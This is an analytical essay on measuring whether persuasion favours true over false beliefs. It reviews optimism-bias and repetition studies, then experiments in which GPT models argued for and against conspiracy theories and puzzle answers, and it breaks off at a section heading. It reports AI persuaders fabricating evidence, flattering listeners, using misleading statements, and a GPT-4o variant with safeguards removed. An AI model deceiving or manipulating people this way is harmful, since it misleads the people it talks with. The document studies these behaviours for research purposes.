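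Garrett and Sharot then gave 142 people a list of 54 everyday events centred on 50. For bad events, people changed their estimates by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 points after bad news. For good events, the changes were 8.7 and 7.8 points. Both differences were significant after adjustment for memory and the size of the first error. This favours a real preference for good news, although most of the evidence comes from the bad events. In their reply, Garrett and Sharot also concede that people with no such preference can produce a large asymmetry. The two sides mainly disagree about which experiments have this flaw.

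### Events that are neither good nor bad

If people change their beliefs more after good news because they want it to be true, they should show no asymmetry for events they don't care about. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Optimism where there is none*, using three preregistered versions of the task with 300 people. They found an apparent bias even for neutral events, but the results varied across samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

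In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) disputed the result. The events in the original experiments had an average probability of about 30 per cent on a scale from 0 to 100, which favours downward shifts. The original main analysis also assumed that direction affected everyone equally, which can make an uncertain difference look significant. When Garrett and Sharot pooled all four of the original paper's experiments, including one with 200 people that its pooled results had left out, the asymmetry was not significant in three of the four other analyses. But the p-values in those three were 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, which is not good evidence that there was no asymmetry.

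Garrett and Sharot also ran their own experiment with 100 people, which they did not preregister. It used the original task's scale of 3 to 77 and events with probabilities from 10 to 70 per cent, which left equal room above and below. The main analysis found no asymmetry for neutral events (p = 0.74), so FORRT's online record of replications lists a failed replication. But when Garrett and Sharot tried three of the critics' other methods, all three gave significant results, two showing larger upward shifts and one showing larger downward shifts. These results support the complaint that the answer depends on the analysis.

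The experiments with neutral events conflict less than their titles suggest. Asymmetry appeared when most events were uncommon and largely disappeared when the events' probabilities were centred on the scale. This supports the critics' warning about the method, but it also suggests that the problem was less severe in the original task.

Research from 2025 has not resolved the dispute. Kube, Huhn and Menzel found in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* that people changed their beliefs more after good news about the climate than after bad news. The effect was small, and a separate, smaller study did not find it. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* treats the bias as established. The underlying problem has also appeared in research on learning from rewards, where *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) shows that learners who treat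 all outcomes alike, but learn less from each new one as they gain experience, can behave as if they had confirmation bias.

The evidence favours a modest real asymmetry in how people revise their own risk of bad events. Its size is uncertain, and studies that used uncommon events on a full probability scale cannot establish it. Discover suggested that the two camps run an experiment together. They could agree in advance on the events and the analysis, which have caused most of the disagreement.

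### Repetition and implausible statements

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen it before. As Bowes and Fazio (2026) note in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, researchers have found this effect even for highly implausible claims and after a month's delay. But it tends to be larger when people don't know the answer. For example, repetition increases belief in a claim about the nearest exoplanet more than belief in the claim that Mars has rings. This could mean that knowledge protects people from repetition, or that the effect has little room to show when almost nobody believes a claim.

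Fazio, Rand and Pennycook examined the second possibility in 2019 with a simulation. Aktepe and Heck (2025) describe and extend their work in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*. The simulation gave each statement an underlying plausibility between −1 and 2. Each time a simulated person judged a statement, the simulation added random variation to that plausibility and recorded "true" if the result was above 0.5. Repetition added the same amount to every statement's plausibility.

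The table shows the results for a boost of 0.4, one of the values in the simulation. The random variation has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Underlying plausibility | Judged true when new | Judged true when repeated | Gain in points | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| −0.5 | 2.3% | 11.5% | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 78.8% | 28.8 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 97.7% | 99.7% | 2.0 | 2.2 |

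Repetition has the same underlying effect in every row, but the gain in points ranges from about 1 to 29. Comparing only absurd claims with uncertain ones might therefore suggest that repetition does not work on absurd claims. Log-odds would give the opposite impression, because these simulated people are not Bayesians.

Fazio and colleagues then showed people half of a set of 80 statements, which ranged from implausible to plausible, and asked them to judge all 80. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers by 4 percentage points on average. The effect was largest for statements of middling plausibility, as expected if repetition gives a constant boost. The estimated peak was not significantly different from 50 per cent, with an interval from 49 to 59.

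That test could not rule out every alternative. In one rival model, repetition really works best on statements of middling plausibility. Aktepe and Heck calculated that if this model were true and the effect was small, the test would have rejected a peak at 50 per cent only 12 per cent of the time. They therefore fitted the constant-boost model and three rivals to every judgement. Assuming all four were equally likely beforehand, the constant-boost model had a 98 per cent probability given the data. In a second set of data, from an experiment by Nadarevic and colleagues, its probability was over 99 per cent.

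All four models used the same curve to link underlying plausibility to answers, so comparing them does not show that the curve is right. If a log-odds curve were used instead, the same constant boost would look like an interaction. The data do show that people's answers can move less on absurd claims without people being less susceptible to repetition.

### Simulating a symmetric listener

Persuasion researchers can use the same approach to test a reported truth advantage. They keep each real listener's starting belief and assigned side, but replace the final belief with that of a simulated listener who responds equally to both sides. They then apply the study's exclusions and analysis to the simulated data. If this produces a truth advantage similar to the study's, the starting beliefs may explain it.

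The simulated listener must also be realistic. The critics' simulation of optimism could be criticized because it assumed a mean ratio of 0.70 when the available data gave higher ratios. In a persuasion study, researchers can set the strength of the simulated arguments so that the average shift across both sides matches the real average. They should also add the random variation they find when people answer twice with no persuasion in between.

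Suppose the true answers start at 70 for half the questions and at 90 for the other half, so the false answers start at 30 and 10. Persuaders move real listeners 14 points toward true answers and 16 toward false ones, so false answers seem to have a 2-point advantage. The table shows what symmetric listeners would do if their average shift were also about 15 points and they answered without noise.

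| How the symmetric listener responds | Toward true answers | Toward false answers | Apparent truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies her odds | 11 | 18 | −7 |
| Closes a fixed fraction of the gap | 6 | 24 | −18 |
| Moves a fixed number of points, stopping at 100 | 13 | 17 | −3 |

The real result of −2 favours the truth more than any of these benchmarks do, so persuasion toward the truth was probably stronger than it looked. A result of −5 would be harder to interpret, because it favours the truth under the first two rules and falsehood under the third. Repeating the simulation many times with noise would show how much each benchmark varies by chance, which matters when the real result is so close to one of them.

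### Neutral comparisons and a full range of claims

A persuasion study also needs something like a neutral event, where starting beliefs differ but truth does not. Researchers could have persuaders argue only for false statements, some plausible and some absurd. Any difference in persuasion between the plausible and absurd statements couldn't come from a difference in truth.

This comparison must use the same scale and spread of starting beliefs as the main experiment. The dispute over neutral events continued partly because the two sides used different scales and probabilities. A neutral experiment in which beliefs have plenty of room to move up or down is a poor guide to a persuasion study in which belief in most true answers starts at 90.

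Sampling claims from the whole range of plausibility, as Fazio and colleagues did, is another safeguard, but it requires a lot of data on the least and most plausible claims. With a boost of the size that Aktepe and Heck estimated from the 2019 data (0.068), repetition would raise belief in an uncertain statement from 50 to 55.4 per cent, but belief in an absurd one only from 2.3 to 3.1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, a study would need about 1,300 independent judgements per condition for the uncertain statement and about 5,800 for the absurd one. A small study that finds no effect on absurd claims is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

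Fazio and colleagues measured plausibility by averaging the answers to new and repeated statements, so their measure includes part of the effect they were studying. Aktepe and Heck prefer to use only the answers to new statements. This is closer to a starting belief, but noise in those answers can then cause regression to the mean. In the 2019 data the two measures had a correlation of 0.99, so the choice mattered little there.

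### How persuasion differs

In the risk task, good and bad news are both accurate averages, so an unbiased person has no reason to trust one more than the other. Arguments for true and false answers, however, may differ in quality, and a symmetric simulation shows only what would happen if they were equally strong.

The risk task also gives people a number inside the scale, which they can overshoot. A persuader pushes toward one end of the scale and gives no figure at which to stop. Adjusting for the distance to the true average, as Garrett and Sharot did, therefore resembles adjusting for headroom only if persuaded listeners treat certainty as their target. Few people who hear a decent argument for day 9 will aim for 100 per cent confidence.

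Repetition also differs from persuasion because a repeated statement stays the same however absurd it is, while persuaders can adapt. They may work harder when a listener is sceptical, or run out of things to say when the claim is indefensible. A constant boost is a natural starting assumption for repetition but only one possibility for persuasion, where researchers would have to test it separately for true and false claims.

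## Conversations with listeners who start undecided

The most direct way to limit the influence of starting beliefs is to recruit listeners who begin near the middle of the scale. Costello and colleagues did this in their experiments on conspiracy theories. The first version of their paper reported three experiments with 2,724 Americans, and a later version added a fourth, for a total of 3,996. When the AI was free to lie, it usually raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it lowered belief more than it raised it.

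### How listeners qualified

A language model first read each participant's description of a theory and screened out those that showed firm belief or outright rejection. Anyone screened out could try once more. An AI then restated the theory in one sentence for the participant to rate. Participants whose ratings fell within the entry range of 25 to 75 could send the persuader up to ten messages.

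Costello and colleagues chose undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides what they believe. If the researchers had tried to talk believers out of theories and sceptics into them, they could have mistaken a difference between the people for a difference between the arguments. Instead, both sides argued about the same kinds of theory with the same kinds of people. Participants also brought their own theories, so the results don't depend on a few dozen questions the researchers picked.

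Listeners in the first experiment started at 55 on average. The published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. The average listener had nearly equal headroom in both directions, with 45 points when the AI argued for the theory and 55 when it argued against it.

### Similar averages when the AI could lie

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. The third also used standard GPT-4o, but with instructions to make only accurate arguments, whichever side it was on. The table gives average shifts in points, with 95 per cent intervals. The truth advantage in the last row is calculated from the two shifts beside it.

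| Experiment | Listeners | Rise when the AI argued for the theory | Fall when the AI argued against it | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) | −1.53 (−4.01 to 0.95) |
| 2. Standard model | 814 | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 0.97 (−1.65 to 3.59) |
| 3. Accurate arguments only | 818 | 4.55 (2.51 to 6.58) | 10.98 (8.70 to 13.3) | 6.43 (3.4 to 9.5) |

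Combining the first two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a truth advantage of −0.3 points (−2.2 to 1.5). This range is consistent with a small advantage for either true or false answers, but not with a five-point one, unless something in the design masked it.

Refusals do not explain this result. In the first experiment, an automated evaluator judged that the AI tried to persuade as instructed in 97 per cent of conversations when told to argue for the theory and 98 per cent when told to argue against it. In the second, the figures were 97 and 99 per cent. The standard safeguards made almost no difference to how often the model tried to promote a conspiracy theory.

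The main analysis adjusted for starting belief with an analysis of covariance that fits a separate line for each side. This makes the estimates more precise, but it doesn't remove the difference in headroom. Random assignment had already given both sides listeners with similar belief in the theory, and the adjustment compares the two shifts at the average starting belief. At an average of 55, the side arguing against the theory has 10 more points of room to move belief than the other side. Comparing the two fitted lines at 50 would give both sides the same headroom.

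This probably makes little difference to the averages. If equally strong arguments moved Bayesian listeners about 13 points from a start of 55, the fall would be about 0.8 points larger than the rise. If listeners instead closed a fixed fraction of the gap, the fall would be about 2.6 points larger. The next table converts the published averages into the other two scores, assuming that listeners in all three experiments started at 55.

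| Experiment | Headroom share (for, against) | Log-odds shift (for, against) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards removed | 0.30, 0.22 | 0.58, 0.49 |
| 2. Standard model | 0.26, 0.23 | 0.50, 0.52 |
| 3. Accurate arguments only | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.19, 0.44 |

In the second experiment, the false side is slightly ahead on the headroom share and slightly behind on the other scores. In the third, the true side leads on every score, by far more than the extra headroom would produce.

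### When both sides must be accurate

Costello and colleagues used an AI system with web access to check the claims in the conversations. In the second experiment, it rated 23 per cent of the claims supporting the theories as false, compared with 4.5 per cent of the claims against them. When the researchers required accuracy, these figures fell to 5.9 and 4.0 per cent. This requirement therefore restricted the side defending the theories much more, because that side had been relying more on false claims.

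This fits with the findings of *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which tested what makes an AI persuasive when it argues against conspiracy theories, in two experiments with 2,193 people. The AI remained about as persuasive when it gave shorter replies, announced that it was trying to change people's minds, or sent a single message instead of holding a conversation. Its effect fell substantially only when the researchers told it to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. If people respond mainly to evidence, the side with better evidence should have an advantage, but it may lose that advantage if its opponent can make evidence up.

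Some of the truth advantage in the third experiment arose because the AI did not always follow instructions to promote the theory. According to the first version of the paper, it tried to do so in only 85 per cent of the conversations where it was told to, compared with 99 per cent compliance when it was told to argue against the theory. When it did not comply, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the conversations that the evaluator classed as non-compliant. These figures imply that belief rose by about 8 points in the other conversations where the AI was told to promote the theory, nearly twice the average for all conversations with that instruction.

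Dropping the non-compliant conversations would have left the two sides with different sets of theories. The researchers therefore took the opening of each conversation, generated the reply the AI would have given under the opposite instruction, and kept only the theories it was willing to argue both for and against. The truth advantage fell to 3.2 points (interval 0.17 to 6.11), about half its size with every conversation included. This is the better estimate of how much stronger the honest case against a theory is than the honest case for it, but the interval nearly reaches zero. The evaluator also judged compliance from the AI's first substantive reply, so an AI that followed its instruction at first and abandoned it later could still count as compliant.

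An AI restricted to accurate claims can still mislead by choosing which ones to mention. In the first version of the paper, the quarter of pro-theory conversations whose claims were most accurate still raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. Those conversations may have involved theories with more real evidence behind them, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy itself reduces persuasion. But it does show that a conversation can strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory without including many outright falsehoods.

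### Newer models

The remaining 1,272 participants were in the fourth experiment, which compared several newer models, all with their standard safeguards in place. The instructions again allowed lying. There was no consistent truth advantage across models, so the similar averages in the first two experiments were not specific to GPT-4o.

GPT-5.2 was the exception because it almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Its truth advantage therefore comes from refusal, and we can't tell from the experiment whether listeners would have resisted its best arguments for them.

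### Large shifts and the room to make them

The average shifts in the first experiment were similar, but large shifts were more common when the AI argued against the theory. In that condition, 16 per cent of listeners moved at least 40 points toward the AI's side, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues found this in an unplanned analysis of the distribution of shifts. They suggest that arguments for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some merit, while arguments against it persuaded a smaller number to give it up more fully.

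The limits of the scale are another possible explanation. A listener's rating can rise by 40 points only if it starts at 60 or below, and fall by 40 only if it starts at 40 or above. In the researchers' example, a participant went from 49 to 99 after the AI argued that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. If that participant had started at 65, the slider could have recorded a rise of at most 35 points.

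The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much this matters, though the paper doesn't report one. If starting beliefs were roughly normal, with a mean of 55, a standard deviation of 11.4 and nobody outside the entry range, about two thirds of listeners had room to rise by 40 points and about nine tenths had room to fall by 40. If large shifts were equally common among people who had room for them, a rate of 16 per cent for large falls would correspond to about 12 per cent for large rises. Lack of room would then explain about 4 of the 9 percentage points between the two sides.

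Headroom can also matter when listeners have enough room to move the full distance in either direction. A person who starts at 55 falls 40 points by reaching 15 but has to reach 95 to rise 40 points, and 95 is much closer to certainty than 15 is. If she is a Bayesian, the fall requires evidence that divides her odds by about 7, while the rise requires evidence that multiplies them by about 15.5.

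If log-odds shifts were normally distributed and equally large on both sides, with an average and spread fitted to the observed falls, about 9 per cent of listeners would rise by 40 points or more. The observed 7 per cent is within the range that chance could produce with roughly 550 people on each side.

Headroom could therefore explain between a little under half and about three quarters of the difference, depending on how people respond to arguments. If they move the same number of points whatever their starting belief, the expected figure stays near 12 per cent, and chance is unlikely to explain the rest of the gap. If they are closer to Bayesian, the rest of the gap may need no further explanation.

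The main text does not test the headroom explanation. The first version's supplement plots the average shift against starting belief for each side, but an average can't show how many people moved 40 points. The data are public, so someone could test the explanation directly by matching listeners who had equal headroom. For example, listeners who started at 45 and heard the case for the theory had the same 55 points of headroom as those who started at 55 and heard the case against it. If large shifts toward the truth are still more common after matching across the whole range, headroom isn't the reason.

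### Corrections after a false argument

Listeners who had heard arguments for a theory then had a second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second experiment, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. People could therefore still accept a correction after hearing false arguments.

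The difference between 19.2 and 13.6 points does not establish a truth advantage. Belief had already risen to nearly 69, so the correction had more room to change it. The researchers also told participants that the first AI had misled them, which gave them a reason to discard its arguments even before they heard the rebuttal. The correction also always came last.

People who heard the false case and then the correction ended at about 49, while people who heard only the case against the theory ended at about 43. The first group had received more help in recognizing that the theory was false but still believed it about 6 points more. Some of the false argument's influence may have remained, or the correction may have been less effective than the original case against the theory. Randomizing the order of the two conversations would help show which.

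### Drift among undecided people

None of these experiments had a no-persuasion control, and a drift of 1 point in either direction would change the measured truth advantage by 2 points.

Suppose ratings of these uncertain theories averaged 60 before the researchers applied the entry range, and that ratings have a reliability of 0.7. Listeners admitted with an average of 55 would drift up by 1.5 points, which would hide a truth advantage of 3 points. If the original average had been 50, they would drift down by 1.5 points, which would create a spurious truth advantage of 3 points, almost all of the 3.2 points left in the third experiment after the adjustment for compliance.

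The stable control groups in earlier studies are partly reassuring about regression to the mean. *Just the Facts* also included 203 people who talked with the AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the medical system, to check for this effect. These studies concerned people who believed in their theories, and *Just the Facts* admitted only those who rated theirs at 50 or above. People selected for high ratings should regress more than people selected from the middle, so stability among believers is a good sign. But believers may also have more settled opinions, while someone unsure about a theory could easily rate it 45 one minute and 55 the next.

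Drift is less of a problem when comparing the two experiments. The truth advantage was 5.5 points larger (1.4 to 9.5, by calculation) when the AI had to be accurate than when the same model could lie. If drift was the same in both experiments, it cancels out of that difference. This depends on the two samples being alike, and the researchers recruited them separately, but the effect of requiring accuracy is still easier to trust than the exact truth advantage in either experiment.

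### Truth always meant a lower rating

Treating every theory as false shrinks any truth advantage by only about a tenth, because the automated fact-check classed 2 per cent of the theories as true and 7 per cent as in between. The larger problem is that persuasion toward the truth almost always meant moving the slider down, so anything that pushes ratings up or down regardless of what the AI argues can be mistaken for an effect of truth.

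One such influence is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. If discussing a theory for ten minutes made people 2 points more willing to endorse it, whether the AI argued for or against it, the experiment would underestimate the truth advantage by 4 points. Repetition could have the same effect, because even an AI that argues against a theory has to keep mentioning it.

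Researchers could remove this problem by asking half of the listeners to rate the opposite claim. For example, some could rate the claim that aircraft trails contain chemicals for controlling behaviour, and the others the claim that the trails are only condensation. Moving toward the truth would then raise ratings in one group and lower them in the other, so a general tendency to agree would favour the true side in one group as much as it favoured the false side in the other.

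Reversing the statement would not solve a second problem, which is that most people already know the accounts that conspiracy theories contradict. In the first experiment, listeners rated the AI 6.15 out of 10 for giving them new information when it argued for the theory, and 5.14 when it argued against it. They also rated its arguments for the theory as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. Listeners shouldn't change their beliefs again in response to evidence they have already taken into account. The AI may therefore have had less new evidence to offer when it defended the accepted explanation, even if the overall case for that explanation was better.

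People had also picked a theory they found partly credible, so an AI arguing against it had to challenge their judgement, and they rated that AI as less collaborative. To separate the effect of truth from the effects of novelty and the discomfort of being contradicted, a study would need to include some conspiracies that really happened but that listeners doubt. An AI arguing for one of these would be telling the truth while contradicting what most people think they know.

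The truth had a strong advantage on one outcome, the mock social media posts that participants wrote. The case against a theory had a large beneficial effect on these posts, while the case for it had little effect. This matters for how far a falsehood might spread. But people choose what to post with an audience in mind, and someone who privately finds a theory more plausible may not want others to know. The posts therefore don't show that listeners found the true arguments more convincing.

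### What an undecided listener knows

Someone who rates a theory at 50 may know almost nothing about it or may have read a great deal on both sides. Both people have equal headroom, but only the well-read one is likely to notice when the AI has invented a document or misquoted an investigation. Costello and colleagues asked people for theories they were unsure about, so they may have selected many listeners who knew very little. This would matter if a truth advantage appears only among people who were already confident, as Jones and colleagues found with reasoning questions.

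Even listeners with the same starting belief brought different assumptions to the conversation. In all three experiments in the first version of the paper, arguments against a theory worked less well, relative to arguments for it, among people more inclined to believe in conspiracies generally. Two people who both rate a theory about a government cover-up at 50 may disagree about how often governments cover things up, and that will affect which evidence they accept.

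The similar averages in the first two experiments are therefore good evidence about people who are unsure of a conspiracy theory and talk to an AI that is free to lie, but much weaker evidence about people who know the subject well. Excluding everyone whose starting belief was 25 or below prevented the floor effects they would have caused, but it also removed many listeners who might have had good reasons to reject the theory.

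## Conversations that vary the listener's confidence

Studies need confident listeners to test whether people who are firmly right resist falsehoods better than people who are firmly wrong resist the truth. Jones and colleagues could test this because they asked each listener 30 questions and then chose what to discuss partly by how sure the listener was of each answer. They found no clear truth advantage among unsure listeners, which fits the near-tie in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the conspiracy study. They found a large advantage among confident listeners, although much of the evidence comes from analyses they had not planned in advance.

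### How confidence decided the questions

Each question has two possible answers. Half are about physics, and the rest cover probability, logic and general facts. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls (it falls) when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and drops it into the pool. In a trial run, 90 students got 47 per cent of the questions right, with an average confidence of 64 per cent, so the students did not favour the true answers overall. The share of correct answers ranged from 19 per cent for the canoe question to 88 per cent for one about the odds of winning a lottery.

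After answering all 30 questions, each listener discussed five of them. In Experiments 1 and 2, the first four were those with her two most confident correct answers and her two most confident wrong answers. For the fifth, the researchers randomly chose either her correct or her wrong answers and used the question she was least sure about in that group. In Experiment 3, the fifth was always the question with her most confident correct answer. In Experiment 4, it came from the same confident answers as the first four and was equally likely to be one she had answered correctly or incorrectly.

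| Experiment | Listeners | Persuader | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Did listeners learn the correct answer after each conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5 | 21% | Yes |
| 2 | 128 students | GPT-4.5 | 23% | No |
| 3 | 420 students | GPT-4.5, or a hint without reasons | 95% | About half of them, at random |
| 4 | 263 adults recruited online | GPT-5, or another participant | 90% | Yes |

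The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people learn to trust a reliable adviser, so the persuader was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. Most of those conversations are a poor test of the truth advantage, because a persuader defending a true answer had often been right before as well. The first conversation avoids this problem because the persuader has no record yet. The fifth avoids it in Experiments 1, 2 and 4, where the researchers varied whether the answer was true independently of the persuader's record.

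The persuader always argued against the listener's answer in the fifth conversation, and the researchers used only those first conversations in which it also did this. Listeners were therefore wrong when the persuader argued for the true answer and right when it argued for the false one. If a wrong listener and a right listener are equally confident, they start with the same belief in the persuader's answer, and that belief has the same room to rise. The scale then can't favour either side, as long as a given rating means the same thing for both listeners.

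### A scale from −100 to +100 and a baseline for chance

Jones and colleagues placed each rating on a scale from −100 (full confidence in the opposite answer) to +100 (full confidence in the persuader's answer). If a persuader argues for day 9 and the listener moves from 40 per cent confidence in day 5 to 20 per cent confidence in day 9, the rating goes from −40 to +20. The researchers halved such changes, so this one counts as 30 points, the same as the raw shift in credence.

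They also counted how often listeners ended up choosing the persuader's answer. Some would have switched without any persuasion, so the researchers compared this success rate with a chance baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

Here c is the listener's confidence in her first answer, written as a fraction. A listener with 20 per cent confidence has a baseline of 40 per cent, and one with 90 per cent confidence has a baseline of 5 per cent. In the fifth conversations, the average baseline was 40 per cent in Experiment 1 but only about 3 per cent in Experiment 3. A success rate of 40 per cent in these conversations would therefore only match the baseline in Experiment 1 but would far exceed it in Experiment 3.

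The formula is an assumption about how people behave, because no group answered twice without hearing from an adviser. People who remember their first answer may repeat it even if they were only guessing, which would make the true baseline lower than the formula's. Others may claim 95 per cent confidence without much thought and change their minds more than 2.5 per cent of the time. These errors affect claims that a persuader beat chance more than they affect the comparison between persuasion toward true and false answers, because the formula gives both sides the same baseline when listeners are equally confident.

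The researchers looked only at disagreements because a persuader who supported the listener's answer had little room to raise their confidence. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the raw shift averaged 53 points when the persuader opposed the listener's answer and −8 when it supported it. Listeners' starting confidence in these conversations averaged 87 per cent, which left a supportive persuader only about 6.5 points to gain. Their confidence had far more room to fall, whether through drift from an extreme rating or because they had begun to distrust the persuader. Averaging over both kinds of conversation would have hidden most of the persuasion.

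### What happened on each side

The table shows how often persuaders won over listeners who had disagreed with them.

| Conversation | Average confidence | Success for true answers | Success for false answers | Planned in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fifth | 21% | 76% | 82% | Yes |
| Experiments 1 and 2, first | About 90% | 84% | 57% | No |
| Experiment 4, fifth, human persuaders | About 90% | 65% | 33% | Yes |
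| Experiment 4, fifth, AI persuaders | About 90% | 78% | 63% | Yes |

In Experiment 1, neither the success rates nor the raw shifts differed significantly between the sides. The estimated truth advantage in raw shift was −7.7 points, with a calculated 95 per cent interval of roughly −20 to 5. The interval is consistent with a small truth advantage, but not with one as large as those in the lower rows. An unplanned comparison of the fifth conversations in Experiment 2 also showed no truth advantage.

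The first conversations of the same two experiments instead showed a gap of 27 percentage points in favour of the truth (p = 0.002). Jones and colleagues had not planned this test, but they suggested that confidence might explain the pattern. They then made confident answers the subject of the fifth conversation in Experiment 4 and predicted a truth advantage, which they found across human and AI persuaders together (p = 0.002). This result is stronger evidence than the earlier ones because the researchers recorded their prediction before they analysed the data.

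The advantage of arguing for the true answer was clear for human persuaders (p = 0.001) but narrowly missed significance for AI persuaders (p = 0.06). This doesn't show that truth helps humans more, because the difference between the two advantages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The researchers suggest that skilled persuaders may be able to make any case sound good. Some earlier work on AI advisers supports this idea, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

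In the fifth conversations of Experiment 1, half the persuaders defended the truth and half defended a falsehood, and listeners' accuracy fell from 51 per cent to 47 per cent. In Experiment 4, with the same split, it rose from 50 per cent to 61 per cent. Conversation therefore helped listeners toward the truth when they started out confident, but not when they started out unsure.

### Confident listeners who are right

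In another exploratory analysis, Jones and colleagues studied the role of confidence more closely by pooling 677 conversations in which an AI opposed the listener's answer. These were 290 first conversations from all four experiments and 387 fifth conversations from Experiments 1, 2 and 4. The AI succeeded 81 per cent of the time when arguing for true answers and 71 per cent when arguing for false ones. The researchers then fitted a model in which the truth advantage could change with the listener's starting confidence.

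| Listener's confidence in her own answer | Success for the truth (listener was wrong) | Success for the falsehood (listener was right) | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Almost all the change comes from listeners who were right. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 per cent, they became much harder to persuade. Listeners who were wrong became only slightly harder to persuade, and that change could be due to chance. Measured as raw shift, the advantage rose from 5 points to 14.

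Rescaling can't remove this pattern, because success is almost equal for true and false answers at 50 per cent confidence and clearly unequal at 90 per cent. The link between confidence and the truth advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

However, the conversations with low and high confidence differed in other ways. Nearly all the unsure listeners were students talking to GPT-4.5 in the fifth conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, where average confidence was 21 or 23 per cent. The confident listeners came from the first conversations and from Experiment 4, which used GPT-5 and older adults recruited online. Few listeners can have started near 50 per cent, so the estimate there depends heavily on the line the researchers fitted between the two groups. Extending the published slopes down to 20 per cent confidence gives about 87 per cent success for truths and 92 for falsehoods.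 This small advantage for falsehood may be real, or it may appear only because a straight line is the wrong shape.

The low-confidence and high-confidence conversations also covered different questions. People tend to be unsure about the same things, and three questions accounted for 40 per cent of the 247 low-confidence conversations in the first two experiments. One, whether a passenger at 30,000 feet could see both coasts of Ireland, accounted for 52 conversations. The other two were about the Earth setting as seen from the Moon and which way sinks drain. Confident listeners more often discussed puzzles like the sourdough starter, which a good argument can settle in a sentence.

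Part of the apparent effect of confidence could therefore be an effect of the subject. The statistical model allowed persuasion to be easier on some questions than others, but it did not allow the truth advantage to vary between questions. In the data, that advantage varied widely and was reversed for a few questions, including whether 0.999… equals 1, where the true answer (yes) was harder to defend. The published p-values therefore probably overstate how certain it is that the result would hold for new questions. A better test would include both a confident and an unsure listener for each question and compare the truth advantage between them.

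### A hint without an argument

Experiment 3 tested whether plausibility alone produces the truth advantage by giving about half of the listeners a hint instead of a conversation. On each of the five questions, these listeners saw a message from "The LLM Assistant" that identified one answer as correct, truthfully or falsely, without giving reasons. They then answered again and explained their choice, as the other listeners did.

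Among listeners who never learned the correct answers, the first four questions gave very different results for the two methods.

| What the listener received | Success for true answers | Success for false answers |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation | 81% | 48% |
| A hint | 25% | 32% |

Hints persuaded fewer people overall, but that can't explain why the truth advantage disappeared. In conversations, the truth advantage was about 1.5 in log-odds. If plausibility alone had produced this advantage and had affected hints equally, hints for true answers should have succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, instead of 25. The difference between conversations and hints was significant (p < 0.001). Jones and colleagues conclude that the advantage arises through discussion, perhaps because questions and replies expose weak reasoning.

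Hinted listeners are also the closest thing in these experiments to a no-persuasion control, because they answered twice with very little persuasion in between. Any general drift toward true answers should have appeared among them.

But most of these conversations have the flaw the researchers avoided in their pooled analysis. In Experiment 3, a persuader was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them, so listeners may have been responding to its record as well as to its current answer. Even without being told the correct answers, listeners who had talked to the unhelpful AI rated it as more deceptive, while those who had received unhelpful hints did not.

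Only the first conversation is free of this problem. The AI's success rate in that conversation was 65 per cent for truths and 59 per cent for falsehoods (p = 0.73), and the gap grew over the next three conversations. In Experiment 2, the gap did not grow, and the researchers took this as a sign that listeners were responding to the truth and not to the persuader's record. By the same reasoning, the growth in Experiment 3 counts against that interpretation.

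The null result in the first conversation isn't strong evidence either. The group without feedback had 97 listeners, and the persuader opposed about half of them on the first question, which leaves around 24 on each side. The 95 per cent interval for the truth advantage would run from roughly −21 to 33 percentage points, which includes the 27 points found in the first two experiments. There were also few first hints, only about 54 on each side even with both feedback groups combined, which gives a margin of error of about 17 points.

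The fifth conversation makes the persuader's record a less likely explanation. Without feedback, the AI that had been wrong four times talked 48 per cent of listeners out of a correct answer, and the one that had been right four times did so with 38 per cent. If listeners had learned to distrust the unhelpful AI, it should have done worse. The evidence therefore somewhat favours an advantage that depends on conversation, but the hints don't prove it.

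A conversation gives people arguments that a hint lacks, but it also makes them think about the question for longer, and some might find the right answer in that time without help. Having a third group discuss the question with an AI that takes no side would separate the effect of the extra thought from that of the persuader's arguments.

The transcripts also don't show that better arguments were responsible. Jones and colleagues had another language model label the tactics in every conversation. AI persuaders used mathematics and scientific principles more often when they defended true answers, but neither tactic was significantly associated with success, whereas flattery and misleading statements were. Because the researchers didn't assign tactics at random, these associations may have other causes. For example, a persuader might use mathematics mainly on hard questions, or flatter people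 who already agree.

### Whether equal confidence means equal belief

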